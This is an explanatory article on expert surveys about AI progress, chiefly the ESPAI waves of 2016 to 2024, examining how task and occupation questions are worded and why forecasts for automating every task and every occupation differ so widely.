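# Concrete tasks as forecasting targets in expert surveys about AI

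## What the surveys are and what they ask

In expert surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular things. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The results draw attention well outside the field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

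In every wave, the researchers' combined answers have put the automation of every task long before that of every occupation, and there is no settled explanation for the gap. In 2024 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the 50% date for every occupation was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The 56-year gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, and the gap was even wider in the three earlier waves. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 waves, that they do not know what accounts for it.

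### Three kinds of question

In a task question, respondents estimate when AI could do one described activity, such as folding laundry. "Could" means roughly that one of the best-resourced laboratories would manage it within a year if it chose to try. The 2023 questionnaire had 39 of these tasks, including games, office and programming work, and a few feats that very few humans could manage, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

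An occupation question is about when machines could do a whole existing job better and more cheaply than human workers. The four occupations AI Impacts asks about by name are truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

Two other questions cover all human work, one by task and one by occupation. Under the ESPAI definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Both also exclude any advantage that comes simply from being human. The example given is jury service, so a respondent who thinks defendants will always insist on human jurors need not choose a later date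 for that reason.

The questionnaire also covers topics that don't involve predicting when a milestone will be reached, including the long-run effects of HLMI, the chance of human extinction and the priority that society should give to safety research. Portfolio notes that the survey's most quoted number comes from these parts, and many readers probably know ESPAI only through them.

### How to read "50% by 2047"

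The 2023 wave produced an aggregate forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves. The resulting curve shows the average probability that machines will have reached the milestone by a given year.

On this forecast, HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, a 40% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2047, and a 50% chance spread over all the years after that. The chance that it arrives in 2047 itself is small.

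The figure is based on an average of probabilities, so it also doesn't mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by 2047. The average would be 50% if every respondent put the chance at exactly 50%, or if half were certain that HLMI would come by then and the other half were certain that it would not. The actual answers ranged widely. The band of statistical uncertainty is narrower around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues point out that this is because the sample was larger. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, and the respondents did not agree with one another any more than before.

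The aggregate forecast can also differ from the typical respondent's answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of FAOL in its table of responses. The survey's aggregate forecast was 2136, which is 120 years after the survey. A journalist could correctly quote either figure, and a reader who saw them in separate articles might think opinion had changed.

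A similar confusion arises between dates and distances. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the time to a 50% chance of HLMI had become about eight years shorter since 2016, from 45 years to 37. This is right, but six years had passed in the meantime, and the date itself had moved only from 2061 to 2059. (The later paper has 2060 for the same wave, also with a distance of 37 years; single years do not matter much at this range.)

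Finally, respondents made their HLMI forecasts on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who expected a world war to halt research for a decade did not have to include that delay in their forecast. The FAOL questions did not include this instruction.

### The four waves

AI Impacts kept the questionnaire nearly the same throughout. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of both 2016 and 2022. The biggest changes were in who was invited and how many people answered. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' page for the newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

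| Wave | When researchers answered | Venues whose authors received invitations | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six as in 2023 | 1,580 |

In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey beyond NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, to include researchers who had published at three more conferences or in the journal JMLR. This wider pool is probably not the only reason for any change in the forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

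In 2019, between the first two waves, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of authors from the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 they contacted, 524 took part. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), their survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. A difference between their dates and ESPAI's may therefore come from the wording.

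AI Impacts collected the answers for the 2024 wave in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so they don't reflect anything that happened in AI during 2025 or 2026. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 e-mail addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. The organisers received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers "at the time", but by its own count the 2023 wave was larger.

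#### Response rates

Of the researchers invited, 17% took part in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These rates are low but not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and longer invitation lists had lower rates. The analysis suggested a rate of about 10% for a list as long as the one used in 2023. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished in 2023 but only 73% in 2022, so the 738 respondents in 2022 include about 200 who stopped partway.

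A low response rate distorts the results if the people who respond think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts paid participants, to attract people with no particular interest in the subject, and said little in the invitation about the survey's content. Grace and colleagues then found similar response rates for most of the groups they compared. They also report that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which makes it unlikely that the sample was filled with people promoting a cause. None of this can fully rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think.

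Who is in the pool may matter more. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so a shift in the geography of AI publishing could move the aggregate forecast without anyone changing their mind. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the 2024 wave think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names.

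#### Random assignment

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigns many of the questions, each to a subset of participants, so no one answers the whole questionnaire. In 2023 each respondent received four of the 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent to give either probabilities for given years or years for given probabilities, and used the same format throughout that person's survey.

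The same holds for the questions about all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (FAOL). The results in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* show that some participants received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The 2023 forecasts are based on 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. The two forecast dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, therefore come from separate groups. AI Impacts assigned participants to the groups at random, so the groups should hold much the same views about AI. With samples of this size, chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. The cause must lie in the questions or in how people interpret them.

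### What the respondents know

The people in the sample are experts in AI research who have recently published peer-reviewed work. They know the current methods and where these fail, and many have watched their own area develop over years. This knowledge helps them judge whether a described activity is within technical reach.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in AI is not the same as skill in forecasting. Their respondents may lack general forecasting ability and may also know little about the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. Research on forecasting has found that subject-matter experts often predict poorly even in their own field. Answering the occupation questions also requires knowing about other jobs, and an AI researcher has no special knowledge of what a surgeon does all day or what that work costs.

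The survey data also show signs of weakness. Respondents gave very different answers to the same question, so most of them must be some way from the truth. Changes in wording that should not matter also shift the forecast dates a great deal, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL may be the largest example. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses has proved fairly accurate in other settings. But averaging helps when individual errors point in different directions, and it does not correct an error that a question's wording induces in everybody. Grace and colleagues treat the forecasts as one piece of evidence among several, and not as a reliable guide to what will happen.

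### Why ask about single tasks

One practical advantage of asking about tasks such as laundry, rather than human-level AI, is that the forecast dates come sooner. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, while the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 24 and 93 years away.

People can check the task forecasts because the dates are near, and having many tasks makes the check more informative. A single 50% forecast is almost impossible to refute. If HLMI has not arrived by 2048, that will be consistent with the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave that outcome a probability of one half. But with several dozen tasks, about half should become feasible by their 50% dates, and if nearly all or hardly any do, something was wrong with the forecasts. This test is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, since one advance in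 AI may make a dozen of them feasible together, but a single question about all tasks at once allows no comparable test. AI Impacts also repeats tasks from wave to wave (32 of the 39 appeared in identical form in 2022), so it can track how opinion about the same task changes.

The tasks can also indicate more general progress. Grace and colleagues treat beating novices at half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of play as a measure of how quickly AI learns from little experience, and folding laundry as a measure of progress in robotics.

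Perhaps the most important advantage of asking about a single task is that respondents have a fairly definite idea of what it means. The date for "every task" depends on which task AI masters last, and each respondent has to decide independently which task that will be. If one answers 2040 and another 2090, they may disagree about the speed of AI progress, or they may agree about it but have different final tasks in mind, and we can't tell which from their answers. A question about folding laundry removes most of this ambiguity, though someone still has to settle which garments the machine must fold, how neatly, and how fast.

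## How a task is worded

ESPAI describes its laundry task in one line: "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." Most of the other task descriptions are longer, and some include examples and references to research papers. Grace and colleagues print all 39 descriptions in an appendix. Adding one condition can change a task that a machine has already done into one that researchers expect to take another 17 years.

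### The parts of a description

Every task description names an activity, and most also set a human standard. These standards vary more than the short labels on the survey's charts suggest. A machine playing a computer game it has never seen only has to do about as well as a novice. It has to match a typical person at transcribing speech and current operators at phone banking. It has to beat professional game testers at Atari games and the best players at Go and StarCraft 2. A few tasks have no human standard. For example, a machine that assembles LEGO sets only has to finish them, however long it takes.

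Some descriptions also limit what the machine may use. For example, one allows it only one labelled image of a new object before it has to recognise that object in real scenes, and another requires it to play StarCraft from a video of the screen. All seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 require the machine to finish without further input from humans. None of the 32 older descriptions has this condition, although the one about mathematical theorems says "autonomously". For most of the older tasks, respondents therefore have to decide whether a person may help, for instance by picking the best of ten drafts.

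Few of the descriptions include a success rate. The StarCraft task requires winning at least half the games, and the theorem task requires proving theorems "routinely". By contrast, panel members for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) estimated when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Without a stated rate, someone who pictures a system that succeeds one time in ten may choose an earlier date than someone who pictures nine in ten, even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

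Respondents have little time to think about how a task is worded. In 2022, AI Impacts told participants that the whole survey would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses".

### What "feasible" means

Grace and colleagues tell respondents to consider each task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to try.

A task can count as achievable even if nobody has built or is selling a system that does it. For example, few organisations have much reason to build a two-legged robot that can outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets. A respondent given that task has to judge whether a well-funded laboratory would succeed if it spent a year trying.

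Under the rule, a task also counts as feasible before anyone demonstrates it. Suppose a lab starts work on a laundry-folding robot in January 2030 and finishes in November. Folding laundry was already feasible in January, ten months before anyone could see it done. If no lab tries, a task could be feasible for decades without any visible sign. A working system is therefore good evidence that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

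This makes the judgment harder for people who work elsewhere. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia, so most of them had to guess at other organisations' budgets, staff and unpublished results.

The task descriptions also set no limit on cost beyond what the lab can afford, whereas HLMI and the occupation questions require machines to do the work more cheaply than people. A robot that folded shirts for fifty dollars each would be too expensive for a clothing shop, but it would meet the laundry description if it were neat and quick enough.

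AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) states the feasibility rule in the same words as the 2023 questionnaire. But the best-resourced labs could spend far more on a year's work in 2023 than in 2016, so respondents in the two waves had to imagine projects of very different sizes.

### Three versions of translation

Three of the tasks concern translation. The easiest requires a machine to translate text about as well as a bilingual person with no skill in translating. It must do so for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

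The wording gives respondents a fairly clear idea of the quality required and lets developers use any training data. The word "most" is less clear. Respondents might disagree about whether a system that handles news and novels but garbles contracts would pass. "Most popular languages" could mean a majority of the popular languages or the ones with the most speakers.

Summaries of a forecast can easily omit the human standard used in the question. The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists translating languages (by 2024) among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", and the caption of the paper's main timeline describes every milestone as expert or professional performance. For translation, however, respondents had forecast when a machine would be about as good as an amateur. The charts in the 2025 paper include this standard, with the label "vs. fluent amateur".

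A second version is about translating speech in a language that is new to the machine. The machine's only material in that language is an unlimited supply of subtitled films, though it may also use training data for other languages "of the kind used now". The description contains no human standard, so respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as an adequate translation. The films come "with subtitles in the new language", which might mean that the actors speak the new language and the subtitles translate it, or that the subtitles themselves are in the new language. In the second case, if the soundtrack were in English, the machine would never hear the speech it is supposed to translate. "Now" meant 2016 for the first respondents and 2023 for later ones, so the permitted data changed while the wording stayed the same.

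In the hardest version, the machine has to translate a text from a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts would, using one other document that exists in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. Respondents are told to assume that the language is difficult and that every word of the text occurs somewhere in the bilingual document. This version is the most precise of the three, but it omits the length of the bilingual document and how long the experts have, even though a team given ten years would set a much higher standard than one given an afternoon.

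The 2016 respondents put these versions 8, 10 and 16.6 years away. The table lists the forecasts for these and the other tasks in this section. The 2016 column gives the number of years from the survey to the 50% date. For the later waves, Grace and colleagues plot most of the task dates without printing the numbers. Their 2023 chart orders the tasks from the nearest date to the furthest, and the last column gives each task's place in that order.

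| Task | Human standard | 2016: years to a 50% chance | 2023: place among 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text | Fluent but unskilled translator | 8 | 9th |
| Translate speech, using subtitled films | None stated | 10 | 16th |
| Translate a newly discovered language | Team of experts | 16.6 | 27th |
| Write a high-school history essay | High grades | 9.6 | 2nd |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | None stated | 8.2 | 1st |
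| Fold laundry | Median clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 24th |
| Win at Go after a human number of games | Best players | 17.6 | 32nd |
| Win at all Atari games | Professional game testers | 8.8 | 22nd |
| Win at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | Novices | 6.6 | 17th |
| Answer factoid questions | Expert with internet access | 7.2 | 4th |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Expert with internet access | 9.8 | 8th |

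The tasks in the first 18 places all had 50% dates of 2028 or sooner, and those in the first 33 had dates within ten years of the survey. The dates in the 2022 survey were on average one year later than in 2023. Grace and colleagues mention minor edits to the descriptions between 2016 and 2022, which updated background notes and did not change the tasks above.

The three translation tasks rank in the same order in 2016 and 2023, and in both answer formats used in 2016. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent in 2016 gave an even chance at 7, 10 and 20 years when asked for years, and chances of 50%, 30% and 20% within ten years when asked for probabilities. Researchers seem to have thought the newly discovered language was harder. We can't tell how much of the extra 8.6 years comes from the shortage of data and how much from the higher human standard, because the easiest and hardest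 versions differ in both.

### An essay, a program and a pile of laundry

The essay task is to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors". The example question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.

Grades are a sensible standard because teachers already award them, so nobody has to invent a new test. But grading differs from school to school, and the description omits the pupils' age, whether the essay needs references, and whether the teacher checks them. A fluent essay with two invented facts about whaling might get an A from a busy teacher and a C from a careful one.

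In the appendix, the short name of the essay task includes the words "without plagiarizing", while the full description only requires that the essay get past a plagiarism detector. An essay copied from an obscure book would be plagiarized but might still get past the detector. Plagiarism software in 2016 looked for copied passages, and some of it now also tries to identify machine-written text. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the essay must pass that kind of check too.

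In one coding task, the machine must write concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The description makes clear that the machine must produce code that sorts lists, not just sort them itself. It also states the inputs, which are a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists at successive stages of a quicksort.

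The quicksort task does not specify what the machine may have seen beforehand. In 2016, many respondents probably pictured a system that works out the procedure from the examples. A language model trained on public code has processed many copies of quicksort and could produce another without using the examples. Someone who counts such code as a success should give an earlier date than someone who thinks "given only" excludes it. The task also includes no test for "concise" or "readable", but this probably matters less, since programmers would agree about most cases for code this short.

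In one task from 2023, a machine gets a set of specifications and has to build a website that takes payments, including the front end, back end and secure payment connection, with no further human input. The task is difficult because the job is large and the machine has to work alone. The description doesn't require readable code, because the result can be judged by whether the website handles payments. Respondents still have to guess how detailed the specifications are, and sufficiently detailed ones would leave the machine few decisions to make.

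Laundry is the clearest of the four. The description sets a standard for both neatness and speed by naming the median employee in a clothing shop, and someone could in principle time employees in some shops. The choice of garments is less clear. Shop staff mostly fold clean, new shirts and trousers on a flat table, whereas "laundry" suggests a heap of household washing with odd socks and fitted sheets. A robot might be able to fold shop clothes years before it could fold household washing.

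The laundry description also has no conditions on hardware or on how the clothes arrive. A purpose-built folding machine seems to be allowed, whereas the LEGO task excludes specialised robots. If a person may lay each shirt flat in front of the machine, the task is much easier.

### Tasks that differ mainly in one condition

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, two months before the first ESPAI wave opened. In the survey's Go task, AI Impacts asked about a machine that could defeat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played, rather than one with unlimited training. According to a note, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

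With that limit, the 50% date was 17.6 years away. This compares a forecast with an actual event, but the difference is large. Respondents thought that learning Go from a human amount of experience was much harder than the problem DeepMind had just solved. In 2023 the task was still near the far end of the list. The limit is somewhat unclear, because Go programs work through many possible continuations before each move, and respondents have to decide whether these count towards the total.

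One Atari task requires a machine to beat professional game testers on all the games, with no time limit, while the other requires it to beat novices on half of them with only 20 minutes of play. The time limit makes the second task harder, but the weaker opponents and smaller number of games make it easier. Respondents expected machines to manage the second task sooner, in 6.6 years against 8.8. Because the tasks differ in all three ways, comparing these forecasts is little help in judging the effect of the time limit.

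The task description includes a better comparison. The original deep Q-network, an early system that learned Atari games by trial and error, outperformed professional testers on 47% of the games after hundreds of hours of play. The 20-minute task requires a system to outperform weaker players on nearly the same share of games. Respondents still put it 6.6 years away, so they must have regarded the limit on practice as a serious obstacle, as they did with Go.

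The two most closely matched tasks on the list are about answering "easily Googleable" questions. In both, the machine has to find answers on the internet and do better than an expert who also has internet access. One task uses factoid questions, such as the number of lizard species in Great Britain, and the other uses open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when you turn on the microwave. The 2016 respondents put the factoid task 7.2 years away and the open-ended task 9.8 years away. Respondents in 2023 also expected the factoid task to be achieved first.

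Grace and colleagues report 50% dates for two research tasks from 2023. The date was 12 years away for replicating a study published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 19 years away for running a new study on a given question and writing a paper that such a conference could accept. In the first task, someone else has already designed the study. But the standards also differ, since the replication has to satisfy the rules of an existing reproducibility challenge and the new paper has to be good enough for reviewers.

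These comparisons are only suggestive. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, but it did not randomly assign versions of the same task that differed in a single condition. Even the two question-answering tasks come with different examples, which may have influenced people. The 2016 groups were also small, with 46 people answering about factoids and 38 about open-ended questions.

The answer format can affect forecasts more than the condition attached to the task. Among the 2016 respondents who gave years, the median for an even chance was 5 years for the 20-minute Atari task and 10 years for all Atari games. Those who gave probabilities rated the 20-minute task less likely within ten years, with a median of 40%, compared with 50% for all the games. For Go, the median for an even chance was 8.5 years among respondents who gave years, but those who gave probabilities put the median chance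 within ten years at only 10%. The 17.6-year figure combines both groups.

### What precision costs

A precise description makes it easier to judge whether a machine has done the task, but also easier to do the task in a way that has little to do with the purpose of the question.

One of the 2023 tasks is to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further on new material) so that it improves on "some predetermined benchmark metric". This is very easy to check, since it only requires comparing two numbers. Grace and colleagues include the task as an example of AI contributing to its own progress. But any improvement on any benchmark is enough, so a system could meet the description by following a standard recipe and gaining a tenth of a point, which would be little evidence of whether AI can speed up AI research.

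The 20-minute Atari task has a similar weakness, despite an attempt to prevent it. The task was meant to test how quickly a machine learns from experience, so it excluded "game-specific knowledge". In 2016 this was a natural way to rule out a program with the rules or a strategy built in. But a model trained on much of the internet may have absorbed manuals and tips for many of these games without anyone intending it. If that counts as game-specific knowledge, the model is disqualified. If it doesn't, the model could win by recalling advice, and the task would no longer measure how quickly it learns from experience.

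Vaguer tasks are harder to satisfy on a technicality. One is for a machine to give "good answers" to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct or how safe it is to see a chiropractor. The task doesn't use a benchmark as a proxy for this ability, and a system that did it well would be useful in roughly the way the description suggests. But two researchers could disagree about whether the same answers are good, and their forecasts would differ for the same reason.

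Adding conditions to a task can close some of the gaps in its wording, but respondents have to interpret each new condition too. The LEGO task excludes specialised hardware, presumably to rule out a machine that can only press bricks together. Respondents then have to decide whether a general-purpose robot arm with fingertips made for LEGO bricks counts as specialised.

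## When the target is a whole job

ESPAI's task questions often include examples, such as the one about whaling, but its occupation questions give only a job title and a short definition. Respondents asked about surgeons have to decide for themselves what surgeons do, and then estimate when machines could do all of it.

### What a job title covers

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs, which lists 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations, or about 18 per occupation. Software developers have 17, including working out what users need and changing existing programs to fix errors.

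A job also includes dealing with problems that fall outside its listed tasks. A truck driver decides what to do when the loading bay is blocked or the customer refuses half the delivery. A task description can leave out such exceptions by specifying what the machine receives at the start, as the quicksort task does, but a question about a whole occupation includes them all. ESPAI's definition requires the machines to work unaided, so a truck that drives itself but needs a person one day in 50 would not make truck driving fully automatable.

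The machines must also be cheaper than human workers, which makes wages part of the forecast. A machine that costs $100 an hour to run might undercut a surgeon but not a shop assistant, so the shop assistant's job could be easier for a machine and still become automatable later than the surgeon's. The cost per machine also depends on how many are built. A self-driving truck costs far more as one of ten prototypes than it does when the manufacturer builds 100,000. The questionnaire leaves respondents to decide which price to use.

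Under the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", truck driving could count as fully automatable even if the law required a person in every cab. The cost condition makes feasibility hard to separate from adoption. Suppose insurers charge more for driverless trucks because they have few accident records for them. One respondent might count the extra charge as part of the machine's cost, while another might ignore it as an obstacle to adoption.

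Jobs also change over time. If machines take over routine operations, surgeons will spend more time on difficult ones, and their job will become harder to automate than it is today. ESPAI's definition doesn't specify whether respondents should judge the job as it is now or as it will be in the future.

### The four occupations since 2016

AI Impacts asks the four occupation questions of the respondents who then forecast FAOL. Grace and colleagues count 97 answers to the FAOL question in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023.

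The table shows when each job had a 50% chance of being fully automatable. As with the tasks, the dates for 2023 appear only on a chart, so those entries come from each job's place among milestones with known dates. The last column compares averages that leave out the most extreme answers, and covers only respondents who answered in years.

| Occupation | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change in the wait, 2022 to 2023 |
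|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Later than in 2016 | 2033 to 2035 | 0.1 years longer |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later than in 2016 | 2031 to 2035 | 3.5 years shorter |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than in 2016 | After 2053, before AI researcher | 5.9 years shorter |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | Earlier than in 2016 | After surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 years shorter |

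For AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median wait of 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. (The same table has 31 to 46 years for truck driver, against 11 in the paper's main results, so some of its rows probably have the wrong labels. No other job in it has a wait as long as the AI researcher's.)

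In both 2022 and 2023, three of the jobs had later forecast dates than in 2016, and only AI researcher had an earlier one. A later date can still mean a shorter wait. Retail sales, for example, was forecast to be 15 years away in 2016 and 8 to 12 years away in 2023. Truck driving was forecast to be 11 years away in 2016 and 10 to 12 years away in 2023, so the forecast wait had hardly changed in seven years.

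The change between 2022 and 2023 is clearest for AI researchers, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. The evidence of a change for surgeons is weak. The interval there is 0.3 to 11.6 years, and Grace and colleagues ran the same test on 39 questions, so one or two would probably show a difference by chance.

Grace and colleagues do not explain why the forecast for AI researcher moved the other way. One guess is that language models had begun to write useful code, and writing code is a large part of an AI researcher's work but a negligible part of a surgeon's.

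In 2023, respondents still expected AI researcher to be the last of the four occupations to become automatable. They also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI researchers may see obstacles in their own work that outsiders miss, or they may overrate how special it is. We can't tell which from the survey, because no surgeons or truck drivers gave forecasts to compare.

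*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts the opposite, that AI research and development "may well be automated before most other work". Its reasons are that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have a commercial reason to automate it and unmatched data on how the work is done. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

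Some of the disagreement probably reflects the three years of progress between the two sets of predictions. Some may come from the job title. Most ESPAI respondents in 2016 worked in academia, where a researcher also teaches and supervises students, while the 2026 argument draws on the work of AI companies.

Running a machine-learning study and writing the paper is a core part of an AI researcher's job. The 2023 forecast for that task was 2042, at least 11 years earlier than the forecast for the whole job. The task has no condition on cost, and it leaves out parts of the job such as choosing the research question.

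The date for the job of AI researcher is also later than 2047, the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes every task an AI researcher does. So the puzzle about "every task" and "every occupation" arises even for a single job.

### Listing jobs and counting tasks

The 2016 forecasts for truck driver and surgeon are 26 years apart, so a reader's estimate for jobs in general will depend heavily on which of the two seems typical. Other researchers have asked about a list of jobs or about tasks across the whole economy.

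In a survey published in 2018, Toby Walsh mainly asked which jobs on a list were at risk of automation over the next two decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the survey's three groups of participants: 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. The experts thought a significant number of the jobs were at risk, but they were more cautious than the readers. They also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later, with median dates of 2061 and 2065 for the two expert groups and 2039 for the readers.

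Using a list of jobs and a single deadline makes the result depend less on any one occupation. The comparison between experts and non-experts is less reliable. Walsh's non-experts were readers of an article about a machine beating people at cards who chose to answer a survey. They may have been more impressed by AI than the general public, which may explain some of the difference of more than 20 years between the two groups.

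Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about particular jobs. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly selected people at two large AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a smaller one on human-level AI. They collected 406 e-mail addresses and received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from the smaller conference.

"Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey" uses questions about "human tasks", defined as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. It distinguishes tasks from jobs with the example of a lawyer, whom AI might not replace entirely even if it could do 50% of the lawyer's tasks. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

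Respondents then estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. For the two higher thresholds they answered twice, once for a collection of separate systems and once for a single broadly capable system. The table gives the median number of years from 2018.

| Share of human tasks | Kind of system | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
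|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Separate systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Separate systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Separate systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Separate systems take 25 years to reach 90% of tasks and another 25 to reach 99%. Those last tasks matter a lot for whole jobs. Suppose every job had 18 tasks and the ones AI couldn't do were scattered at random. AI could then do every task in only 15% of jobs when it could do 90% of all tasks, and in 83% of jobs when it could do 99%. Difficult tasks are likely to be concentrated in certain jobs, so at the 90% stage AI could do more than 15% of jobs in full, but the share of jobs would still be well below the share of tasks.

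Because the question covers all paid work, nobody has to pick a representative job. The thresholds also keep the date from depending on the single hardest task, as it does when the question covers "every" task. In the 2016 ESPAI wave, the forecast for automating every occupation was about 120 years away. But the threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the standard in ESPAI was "better and more cheaply" and the standard in the other survey was a typical person's level.

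The disadvantage is that respondents have to estimate a percentage of something they can't count. The number of tasks depends on how finely a catalogue such as O*NET divides the work, and a task that millions of people do every day counts the same as one that a few specialists do once a year. Someone thinking in hours worked would give a different percentage. The answers show some sign of this difficulty. If the share rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten, it reaches 50% after seven and a half, but the median answer to the direct question about 50% was ten years.

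The results also depend on who was in the sample. People from the conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines, and they supplied more than a quarter of the complete answers. Of the 164 respondents, 15 answered more than 5,000 years for the 99% thresholds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never".

### Tests of AI on paid work

Researchers now also test AI directly on tasks that people do for a living. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 30 worker-supplied tasks from each of 44 occupations. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI chose occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work, favouring those with the largest total pay in the biggest sectors of the US economy. These are under 5% of US occupations, and a good score would be little evidence of whether AI could drive a truck. Even for the 44 occupations, a good score would show only that AI can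 do a sample of the work, which is not enough to establish that it could do the whole job.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, the success rate on most text-based tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

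The standard for that projection is "minimally sufficient quality", which is much easier to meet than ESPAI's "better and more cheaply". The study also includes only tasks that a language model could address, so it leaves out the physical parts of jobs. Even if AI succeeds at 97% of a job's tasks, someone still has to identify the 3% it got wrong.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This pattern might shorten the delay between AI doing parts of a job and doing the whole job. If AI improves at a similar pace on all the tasks in a job, the last one won't be decades behind the first. Such even progress is more plausible for a job done entirely in text than for one such as surgery, which combines conversation, judgment and work with the hands.

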